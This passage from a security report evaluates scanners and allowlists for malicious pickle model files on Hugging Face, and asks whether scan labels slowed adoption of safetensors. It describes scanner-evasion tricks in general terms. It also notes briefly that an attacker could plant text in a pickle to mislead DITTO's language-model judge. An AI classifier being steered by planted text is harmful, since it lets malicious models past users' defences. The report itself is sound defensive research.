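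JFrog's researchers also set the standard for judging the files. According to JFrog's product manual, they developed the verification system that determines whether a flagged model is malicious. If that system cleared a malicious model by mistake, it would appear in JFrog's figures as another false positive removed. The company also had a commercial reason to stress other scanners' false alarms. Its announcement promotes JFrog Curation, a paid product that blocks dangerous models, and offers a free trial of another product.

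Other researchers' results support the first claim. Qin and colleagues found that all 21 files labeled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories were harmless. *SafePickle* reports that about 98% of flags on the hub are wrong, and the share was 98.6% in Ali and Case's test. None of these three papers tested JFrog's scanner, so they don't support the second claim, and Hugging Face's page about the scanner gives no figure.

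### A separate allowlist for each library

An allowlist is practical only if it includes enough functions for ordinary models to load. Weights-only loading uses one default list for all PyTorch models. Kellas and colleagues compared this list with the imports in 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickles. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed an import the list did not permit. Those repositories had a total of 79.6 million downloads in a month.

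Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make a separate allowlist, which they call a policy, for each library. A harmless model file should need only the classes and functions that rebuild the library's model objects. These are defined in the library's source code, so PickleBall can work out the policy before anyone downloads a model.

PickleBall starts with the class of model that the user expects to load. In Kellas and colleagues' toy library, a model object contains one tensor. PickleBall adds the model class to the permitted imports, then examines the tensor class. That class's `__reduce__` method returns a function for reading weights, so PickleBall permits model files to import and call that function. It then examines the types of the function's arguments, and continues until there are no new classes to examine. Nothing in the library leads to `os.system`, so PickleBall leaves it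 off the allowlist.

PickleBall keeps separate lists for imports and calls because its analysis often permits more than a model needs. The policy for sentence_transformers, a text-search library, permitted 1,087 imports, though the tested models used five. But it let a file call only 61 functions.

The analysis can also permit too little, since Python programs can attach new data to an object after creating it. For example, a model may contain leftover details of its training that are not in the library's class definition. When PickleBall reaches an unknown import, it substitutes an empty stand-in object and raises an error only if something tries to use that object. This lets many models with leftover training data load and run normally.

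### How PickleBall performed

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. They found the libraries by reviewing 400 popular pickle models on Hugging Face. Earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious files on the hub, and the other two were the team's own models that got past scanners. A harmless model passed only if it loaded and produced the same output for a test input as it did without PickleBall.

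| Tool | Harmless models flagged or refused | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 (6.3%) | 9 (10.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 0 | 40 (47.6%) |
| Weights-only loading | 95 (37.7%) | 0 |
| PickleBall | 51 (20.2%) | 0 |

PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, or 79.8%, and blocked every malicious file. ModelScan raised fewer false alarms but missed nine malicious files. Five of them used functions not on its denylist, and three loaded a second payload that it did not detect. The ninth had more than one `STOP` opcode, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first. ModelTracer monitors only four kinds of system call, so it missed payloads that read or wrote files.

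Results varied widely by library. For 11 of the 16 libraries, PickleBall and weights-only loading both accepted every model. Weights-only loading refused all 95 models from flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO, while PickleBall loaded 46 of them. But PickleBall failed on two models from MeloTTS, a speech library, that weights-only loading accepted. Those models loaded a second pickle while running, which called a function outside PickleBall's policy. Weights-only loading did much worse here than in the survey of repositories, where it would have refused 15.4%, because 38% of the test models came from the four libraries it could not handle.

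YOLO models accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent names. For example, a policy might permit `yolov5.models.common.Conv` while the model file calls the same class `models.common.Conv`. Qin and colleagues instead say that YOLO models need customised or potentially harmful functions such as `getattr`. If names are the main problem, better engineering could make many of these models load without weakening the policy, but supporting models that need `getattr` may mean permitting a potentially harmful function.

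Both Qin and colleagues and Ali and Case found that one of the 84 files labelled malicious, a copy of a text-analysis model called `twitter-roberta-base-sentiment`, contained no payload. PickleBall blocked it only because none of its policies covered the transformers library. With that file counted as harmless, PickleBall stopped all 83 malicious files and blocked 52 of 253 harmless ones.

None of those 83 files was designed to defeat PickleBall. Most used functions such as `eval` that no sensible policy would permit, and the two files the team made itself were designed to get past denylists. The test shows that PickleBall stops the attacks people have used so far, but not how well it would resist an attacker who had read the policy.

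The system took a median of 14 seconds to produce a policy for a library, and enforcing the policy added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading. But the team first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand because the analysis program could not read some newer Python features. They also used PyTorch's weights-only list for the parts of PyTorch that were too complex to analyse.

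### Different tests, different error rates

Three papers from 2026 tested the same open-source scanners and got very different results. Ali and Case used PickleBall's files. Qin and colleagues built PickleBench, which has 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. *SafePickle* used 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. Each cell of the table shows the share of harmless files that the tool flagged, then the share of malicious files that it missed.

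| Tool | Ali and Case | Qin and colleagues | *SafePickle* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 6.3% / 10.7% | 4.9% / 8.4% | 100% / 0% |
| picklescan | 6.3% / 6.0% | 28.7% / 0% | 100% / 2.5% |
| Fickling | 100% / 97.6% | 99.5% / 1.2% | 14.3% / 42.9% |

The test files explain only some of these differences. PickleBench contains 83 of the malicious files that Ali and Case used, yet Fickling missed nearly all of them in one test and almost none in the other. Ali and Case report that Fickling could not read PyTorch's archives and crashed on some opcodes. *SafePickle* found that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in PickleBall's collection, while two other teams found that it flagged 16 of 252. Researchers have to choose which version of each tool to use, how to give it files and how to turn its report into a yes or no. These choices can affect the results more than the tool's list of functions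 does.

They also have to decide what to do with files that a scanner cannot read. Qin and colleagues left these out of the error rates. ModelScan could not read 218 of their 1,051 files, nine of which were malicious. It missed 7 of the 83 malicious files that it did read, which gives the 8.4% in the table. Counting the nine unread malicious files as misses would raise this to 17%. picklescan's 0% also leaves out seven malicious files that it could not read, whose pickles were hidden in unusual packaging.

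Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as "malicious". Ali and Case ran the 84 malicious files from PickleBall's test and found that 23 did nothing harmful, including 16 that only printed text. A scanner that examines imports is scored as correct for flagging those 23, since the same function could run a worse command, while a tool that looks for harmful behaviour is scored as missing them.

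### Tools that look at behaviour

Ali and Case built a tool of the second kind, ModelShield. It loads and runs each model in a separate process and records the process's requests to the operating system. It looks for harmful sequences of requests, such as opening a connection to an outside server and starting a command shell through it. On PickleBall's files, it raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 labelled malicious. Of those 37, 23 did nothing harmful, one had no payload, nine needed Windows or software packages that were missing, and four were faulty or incomplete.

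Zero false alarms among 252 harmless files is a good result, but the sample is too small to rule out a 1% false alarm rate. A tool with that rate would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 252 files, and it would raise 9,999 false alarms on the imaginary hub.

Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026, and it found 41 malicious ones. Among the static scanners, ModelScan caught 12 of the 41, picklescan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. The comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 exclude any malicious models it missed. In the test on 10,000 models, where the static scanners chose the candidates, ModelShield found only five of the eight malicious models.

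Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One, `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model`, was presented as a Qwen2 model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was 10.2 kilobytes. It opened a reverse shell and used PyTorch's old TAR layout to avoid scanners. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, reduces false alarms without running the scanned model. It picks out the steps in a pickle that involve unfamiliar functions and uses a language model to judge whether they look like an attack. On PickleBench it flagged 0.7% of harmless files and missed no malicious ones, but its accuracy depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly obvious demonstrations, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made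 no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the pickle to mislead the language model, though one such attempt failed.

*SafePickle* uses a simpler signal, the proportion of each opcode among a file's instructions. Its best classifier beat the existing scanners on the paper's own files. On PickleBall's collection, without retraining, it caught 93% of the malicious files but also flagged 39% of the harmless ones. A classifier trained on one collection can mistake harmless files that use unfamiliar libraries for attacks.

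### Fickling's shared allowlist

In September 2025, Trail of Bits added a different kind of allowlist to Fickling, a single list for machine-learning models in general. The team first defined a safe import as one that cannot run code, read or change parts of an object, reach other Python objects or start loading another pickle. `getattr` does not meet this definition, so the team could not make YOLO models load by adding it to the list.

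The team then examined 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and put the harmless imports on the list. Most of the files used the same few imports, so a short list covered them.

Trail of Bits tested Fickling's allowlist on clean files from Hugging Face and on malicious files made by injecting payloads into files from the clean set. Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. This is promising, but the company designed the list, the test and the attacks. The clean files also came from the same hub as the files used to build the list, so Fickling may reject more than 1% of models from less popular libraries.

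The 2026 papers do not settle this. Qin and colleagues write that the default allowlist they tested permitted only a few built-in names such as `set` and `bool`. That does not match a list drawn from 3,000 model files, so they probably tested a different mode of Fickling. Ali and Case also tested Fickling as an ordinary scanner, as did *SafePickle*. Fickling's poor results in these papers are a reason not to rely on its default scan, but they are little evidence of how well the newer list works.

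### What an allowlist costs

ModelScan and picklescan missed some of the 41 malicious models because their denylists lacked functions for sending email, transferring files and timing code. An allowlist blocks these functions, but it also blocks harmless classes from new libraries. Users can't tell from the block alone whether an import is an attack or just unfamiliar.

When a model is refused, Fickling and PyTorch both let users add names to their allowlists. A careful user would read the library's code first, but one in a hurry may permit any name in the error message, including an attacker's function. If a library's developers turn off the restrictions for everyone, as flair's did, its users lose the protection even for files that would have passed.

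A function on the list may also be unsafe. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions in an unexpected order, or give them harmful arguments. They knew of no such attack on PickleBall, and Qin and colleagues knew of none that used the functions on PyTorch's list. But such attacks have worked against other allowlists, and PickleBall's policies give an attacker about 60 functions to choose from.

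The program that enforces the list can have flaws too. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes one in PyTorch's weights-only loading. A specially made file could corrupt memory and possibly run code, even with the protection turned on. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, and at the end of January 2026 the entry listed no known exploitation. A rule meant to detect this flaw also caused some of the 91 false alarms that ModelAudit raised on PickleBall's harmless models.

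### Checking at the hub or at loading

A hub can check a file once for everyone who might download it and remove an attacker's uploads, without visitors having to install anything. But the hub does not know which program or library version each person will use to load the file, so it has to predict how that program will read it. The parser mismatches in picklescan show how often such predictions fail.

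Checking imports when a file is loaded avoids much of this problem. By the time PickleBall or Fickling checks an import, the loading program has already found the pickle and opened its archive, so a misleading file extension or a wrong checksum does not hide the pickle. The check also works on files from other hubs or from a colleague. According to its PyPI page, Fickling hooks into Python's pickle module and blocks any file with an import outside its allowlist. A developer can turn this on with one function call at the start of a program, but programs without that call remain unprotected.

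PickleBall also requires the model's expected class, which users can usually find in the model's documentation. Kellas and colleagues suggest that library developers could generate a new policy for each release and distribute it with the library. Until developers do this, users have to generate policies themselves.

When a hub wrongly flags a model, every visitor to the page sees a warning about an innocent author's work. A loading program that wrongly refuses a model affects only the person trying to load it, who cannot use it until they find another version or change the allowlist. The program also does not have to determine whether the author is an attacker. A 1% error rate that would produce 9,999 false alarms on the imaginary hub would block only one model in a hundred for someone loading files at work.

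Hubs could also run slower, more careful checks than they now run on every file. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day, not counting download time, so three copies could keep up with the roughly 12,000 new models a day that Cisco estimated the hub receives. But the hub should not use such a tool to overrule its static scanners. If it had removed every flag that ModelShield did not confirm in the test on 10,000 models, three of the eight malicious models would have lost their warnings. Two of these crashed the loading software before their payloads ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more while ModelShield was monitoring it.

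## Did scanning slow the move to safetensors?

Scanning could have slowed the move to safetensors by making pickle files look safe. If a hub labels a pickle file clean, users may take the label as proof that the file is safe and have less reason to ask for safetensors, so authors keep uploading pickles. Researchers have some evidence that scanning reassures users, but they have not shown that this delayed the move, and other explanations fit the history of the migration better.

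### Scanning and safetensors from 2021 to 2026

Hugging Face had been scanning uploaded models for about ten months when it released safetensors in September 2022. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) traced how the format spread. The first safetensors files in its sample appeared six days after the release, when a contributor to the safetensors software added them to the repositories of two language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

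Hugging Face then offered a conversion tool. Anyone can give it the address of a public repository with a PyTorch model, even one they don't own. The tool makes a safetensors copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept, reject or ignore. Casey and colleagues date the first recorded conversion to 7 November 2022.

Hugging Face commissioned the Trail of Bits audit with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, before making safetensors the default. The audit report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), is dated 3 May.

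EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* listed the remaining steps for the transformers library, which would install safetensors for every user and later save models in that format by default. Default saving would have to wait "a few months", until enough people had the software to open the new files. The library's developers planned the same order in a GitHub discussion.

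Until November 2023, most of the safetensors files in Casey and colleagues' sample came from the conversion tool. Most of the files that authors added without it came later. Casey and colleagues don't link this shift to a change in transformers, but one would expect it if authors updated the library and kept saving models as usual.

Other libraries switched in stages. For example, sentence-transformers saved some parts of its models only as pickles until a developer proposed on GitHub making safetensors the default for those parts too.

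Transformers v5, the library's first major release in five years, came out in January 2026 (*Transformers v5 release notes*). It removed the option to save models as pickles, according to *The Breaking Change* (alm0stsurely, 2026).

In April, Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls safetensors the default format for sharing models on the hub. The format's developers were working with PyTorch's team so that PyTorch could use it. Until that happens, an author who calls `torch.save` directly produces a pickle file.

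| Date | Scanning on Hugging Face | Move to safetensors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Scans of model files begin | |
| September 2022 | | First release |
| November 2022 | | First recorded conversion by the tool |
| May 2023 | | Audit report |
| October 2024 | Protect AI's scanner added | |
| March 2025 | JFrog's scanner announced | |
| October 2025 | VirusTotal added | |
| January 2026 | | Transformers stops saving pickles |
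| April 2026 | | PyTorch Foundation takes over the project |

Safetensors became the hub's default format during the same years that Hugging Face added more scanners. Scanning did not stop the move, though it may have slowed it.

### How much pickle is left

Estimates of the migration's progress vary widely, mainly because researchers have counted different things. In the table, a popular repository is one with about 1,000 or more downloads a month.

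| Repositories counted | Number | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created before September 2022 and still edited in 2024 | 1,032 | About 39% had a safetensors file from the conversion tool | Casey and colleagues |
| Popular, of any age, in March 2025 | 16,661 | 44.9% contained a pickle | Kellas and colleagues |
| Popular, created between July 2025 and June 2026 | 10,023 | 9.3% contained a pickle | Qin and colleagues |

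The 39% is an estimate. Casey and colleagues report that 394 repositories, 98.7% of those that had used the tool, kept their old PyTorch files, which implies that about 399 of the 1,032 repositories had converted. The sample leaves out repositories that nobody edited in 2024, so it probably overstates the share of old repositories that have moved to safetensors. Even in this fairly active group, PyTorch's pickle-based format was still the most common in 2024.

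Because authors rarely delete the old pickle file, the 44.9% includes many repositories that already offered safetensors. Kellas and colleagues write that 21% of popular models were available only as pickles, but they also count 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of their sample. They don't explain the difference. Either way, most of the popular repositories had an alternative to pickle by March 2025. The pickle-only group still included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

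Some of the remaining pickles don't contain a model. Kellas and colleagues found that some adapted versions of the language models Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. A repository like this counts as containing a pickle even if all its weights are in safetensors.

Download totals probably overstate the remaining use of pickle. According to *PickleFuzzer*, repositories containing pickles had 2.1 billion downloads a month in March 2025, up from 500 million two years earlier. But about 1.7 billion of those came from repositories that also had safetensors files. Hugging Face counts downloads by repository, so the total doesn't show which file people used. By 2023, transformers chose the safetensors file when both were available and the user had safetensors installed, so many of those 1.7 billion downloads probably never involved loading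 a pickle. The roughly 400 million downloads from pickle-only repositories are a better measure of how many people still depended on the format.

The hub was also growing quickly. Kellas and colleagues' first measurement, in early 2023, covered 2,296 popular repositories, and their last covered 16,661, a sevenfold increase. Downloads from repositories with pickles rose about fourfold over the same period, so pickle could lose share to other formats even as its downloads increased.

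Qin and colleagues' 9.3% is the best figure for recent uploads, but the drop from 44.9% doesn't measure how many authors converted their models. Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of all ages and identified pickles by file extension. Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories, checked doubtful files, and excluded 580 that did not need pickle. A repository without a pickle also doesn't necessarily use safetensors, since it may use GGUF or another format.

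Even with these differences, pickle is now much less common in new popular repositories than it was across popular repositories in 2025. Much of the remaining problem is in older repositories. The most recent broad figure for the whole hub, including models that hardly anyone downloads, is from Zhao and colleagues' 2024 search, which found that more than half of the models used a pickle-based format.

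### Does a clean label reassure people?

Most pickle files on Hugging Face get a clean label. Of the 9,544 pickles that Qin and colleagues found in new popular repositories, the hub labelled 5,840 (61%) "safe", 2,998 (31%) "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no result for 685. Nearly a third of the files therefore had a warning, which would probably not reassure users.

The effect would also be mostly limited to one hub. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) reviewed five hubs and found documented scanning only on Hugging Face. Even there, people who download a model with a line of code may never see its label.

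Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed users about model sharing. They recruited people through social media and direct contact, without telling them that the survey was about security. Sixty-two people answered, and the results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 had machine learning or AI as their main field, and nine had cybersecurity.

Thirty-nine of the 53 respondents (74%) said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face. The researchers call their results indicative because the sample was small. Even if the 53 had been a random sample of users, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

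The answer also doesn't show that people take a clean label as proof of safety. The question was about hubs that scan, and respondents did not have to judge a particular pickle labeled "safe". Someone can reasonably feel somewhat more comfortable on a hub that scans, because scanners catch some attacks. The reassurance is false only if people trust the scan more than they should.

The survey has clearer evidence of misplaced trust in protective settings. Respondents looked at short scripts that loaded a model with a security setting turned off or on. The settings were `safe_mode` in Keras and weights-only loading in PyTorch. Respondents rated their comfort from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort.

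| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Digregorio and colleagues then found several ways to run code despite `safe_mode`. Keras's developers fixed these flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on the setting as a security barrier. The name "safe mode" had apparently led people to trust the setting more than they should have, and a "safe" label on a scanned file could have the same effect.

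A test on Hugging Face showed that such a label can be wrong. Researchers uploaded two malicious files in the non-pickle format of Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced as a safer way to share scikit-learn models. Loading either file would open a command shell. The hub labelled both files "Safe", although none of its scanners supported Skops.

The survey and this test make it likely that scanning gives some users false confidence, but how many is unknown. Some users may have worried little about pickle files even before seeing a label, perhaps because they had never heard of the danger. Of the 53 respondents, 25 did not mention code execution as a concern about a script that had PyTorch's protection turned off and could run anything in the file. EleutherAI also said in its announcement that the danger of pickle was well known among security specialists but not in the wider machine-learning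 community.

### Did reassured users stop asking for safetensors?

Digregorio and colleagues did not ask about safetensors or converting models, so their survey can't show whether the 39 people who felt more comfortable had become less interested in a safer format. They suggest that future research look at how people view safetensors and similar libraries.

Pull requests from the conversion tool are a rough measure of demand for safetensors. Casey and colleagues found them in 35,094 repositories, and a public list that Hugging Face kept until spring 2023 already had 8,333 of them. This suggests that thousands of people, or a smaller number of very active ones, wanted safetensors versions while the hub was scanning pickles. There might have been more requests without scanning, but there is no comparable hub without scanners to compare against.

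Many of these people may have wanted safetensors for reasons other than security. In one discussion that Casey and colleagues read, a developer explained that the point was more to load models faster in WebUI, an interface for running them, than to take precautions. EleutherAI announced that safetensors made loading around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. A clean label doesn't make a pickle load faster, so it gives these users no reason to lose interest in safetensors.

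Other users want safetensors because their software refuses to load the pickle. In the Hugging Face discussion *model weight issue*, krupali4655 could not load RS-EoT-7B, a model available only as pickle files. The user blamed a security block in newer versions of transformers and PyTorch, and pointed out the lack of a safetensors version. Nobody had confirmed the diagnosis, but someone whose software blocks pickle files needs another file regardless of the scan result.

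Casey and colleagues also analysed 418 posts and discussions about safetensors from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face, and sorted them into five themes, including safe serialization, errors and adapting to the format. None of the themes was about scan labels. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because someone who no longer feels a need for safetensors is unlikely to post about it.

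### Why authors kept their pickle files

Casey and colleagues found that model owners had accepted only 13.9% of the conversion tool's pull requests and left 83.5% open. The share accepted rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Owners accepted 93% of the pull requests made by Hugging Face staff.

Owners may leave a pull request open because they distrust the tool or the format, as Casey and colleagues suggest. Others may have left the hub years ago, may never read notifications, or may have seen a clean label and decided that converting was unnecessary. These cases look the same in the data, so the 83.5% shows that the migration stalled in many repositories but not why.

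Owners gave some reasons in their comments, though only 27 of the pull requests had at least two comments from people. A frequent concern was whether the converted model still worked. Some owners reported corrupted files, worse performance or models that failed to load. One found that the converted file behaved like the original model instead of their refined version of it.

Hugging Face's developers discussed a technical cause of such doubts. Some models have tied weights, meaning that two parts of the model share the same tensor, and safetensors handles these differently from PyTorch. The tool checked the converted model's output but not the intermediate values the model calculates. An owner with a working pickle therefore had good reason to spend time testing the new file first.

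The tool also had a security problem, because it loaded pickles with `torch.load` to convert them. In February 2024, HiddenLayer described how an attacker could use this to hijack the conversion service. Casey and colleagues recorded 131 conversions on a single day in March 2024. They suspect that Hugging Face had released a fixed version of the tool but found no firm evidence.

Existing programs are another reason to keep pickles. Deleting a pickle may break every script that loads the file by name, which would explain why 98.7% of converted repositories kept theirs. When transformers dropped pickle saving, it also broke part of LlamaFactory, a popular tool for adapting language models, which could no longer upload finished models to the hub. LlamaFactory was still passing transformers the setting that used to choose between the formats, and alm0stsurely had to fix it.

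People are also slow to change where scan labels play no role. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras 3.9 fixed a serious security flaw, versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer releases. The researchers don't treat this as proof, but it suggests that many people in machine learning are slow to update even when they have a security reason to.

Some files take extra work to move to safetensors because they contain more than tensors. Training settings, for example, need a different format, such as JSON. Casey and colleagues found one project whose developers turned off safetensors saving because their model could not support it. Kellas and colleagues also point to problems converting models between frameworks, and to the many developers used to PyTorch and its default format.

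All of these causes would have delayed the move even on a hub with no scanners. A clean label might have added to the delay, for example by helping an owner decide that testing a converted file was not worth the time. But the best-documented changes came from tools and default settings. The conversion tool accounted for 95.7% of the 418 commits that added safetensors files in Casey and colleagues' sample. Authors who use their library's default format will switch when the default changes, whether or not they trust the hub's scanners.

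### Did warnings push authors to convert?

Scanning could also have sped up the move. An author whose harmless model has a warning can often remove the cause by saving the weights as safetensors and deleting the pickle. The author of a popular model has a strong reason to do this, since a warning may put off users. Hugging Face also lists a pickle's imports on its website, and some people may have learned from this that a model file can run code.

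There is little direct evidence for this effect either. The warning stays as long as the flagged pickle does, so if warnings had driven most conversions, more authors would probably have deleted their old files. Almost none did. But Casey and colleagues did not record which files had warnings, and most of the old files in their sample may have had clean labels. If a few authors converted because of a warning, that would be hard to see in these figures.

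The evidence is clearer that Hugging Face promoted safetensors while it scanned pickle files. Its *Diffusers documentation* for version 0.13.0 called the hub's own protection against malicious pickles "not a silver bullet" and recommended safetensors. EleutherAI's announcement acknowledged that the partners could do no more about existing PyTorch files than flag suspicious ones. People who read these pages learned that scanning was no substitute for the new format. Far more people probably saw the labels, and Hugging Face's later promise of "comprehensive protection" gave a different impression.

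The two effects can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 repositories contain pickles, and without scanning 200 of their owners (20%) would convert within a year. Now suppose the hub scans the repositories and gives 650 a clean label and 350 a warning, roughly the proportions that Qin and colleagues found for files. If clean labels lower the conversion rate to 18% and warnings raise it to 24%, 117 owners in the first group and 84 in the second will convert, for a total of 201. Scanning would have made almost no difference overall, even though clean labels slowed some owners down. The conversion rates in this example are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

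Scanning may also have reduced the pressure on Hugging Face to set a date after which it would refuse new pickle files. But the company released safetensors less than a year after it began scanning, so scanning had not persuaded it that pickle was safe enough. Only the company could say whether it ever considered a cut-off date and whether the scanners influenced that decision.

### What would show that reassurance caused delay

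A user can trust a "safe" label too much without slowing the migration, for example if the model author's library already saves in safetensors. Accurate labels can also cause delay. Almost all pickles on the hub are harmless, so a clean label is usually right about the file. But if many users see clean labels and stop asking for safetensors, the hub keeps a dangerous format for longer.

There is moderate evidence that scanning gave false reassurance, from a small survey, some mislabelled test files and a clear effect from a setting with a comforting name. The only evidence that it delayed the move to safetensors is that the move was slow, which old repositories, doubts about conversion and default settings could explain on their own.

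Hugging Face probably already has the records needed to test whether scanning slowed the move to safetensors. When a new scanner changes a file's label, researchers could compare how often owners accept conversion requests before and after the change. They would also need to track similar repositories whose labels stayed the same, because a new version of transformers or the conversion tool could increase conversions everywhere. The addition of JFrog's scanner in March 2025 would be a good case to study if it cleared many files that previously had warnings.

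If owners in such a study converted less often after a warning disappeared, the reason could be that the clean label reassured them or simply that the warning no longer bothered them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need files with no label. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickles without a scan result, but these may be unusual in other ways, such as their size or packaging.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. For a few months, the hub could replace "safe" with "no known threats found" on a random half of the repositories whose pickles pass the scan. It could count conversion requests, accepted requests and new safetensors uploads in each half. If the word "safe" slows the move, the half with the new wording should convert faster, and the difference should come mainly from people who visit the website and see the label.

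The hub could also count downloads of each file, which would show whether people choose the pickle when a repository offers both formats. Researchers could contact a random sample of the owners who left conversion requests open. A few hundred replies would show how many had tested the new file and found a fault, how many had never noticed the request, and how many thought a clean scan made conversion unnecessary. Owners who have abandoned their accounts would not reply, so researchers would have to check separately when each owner was last active.
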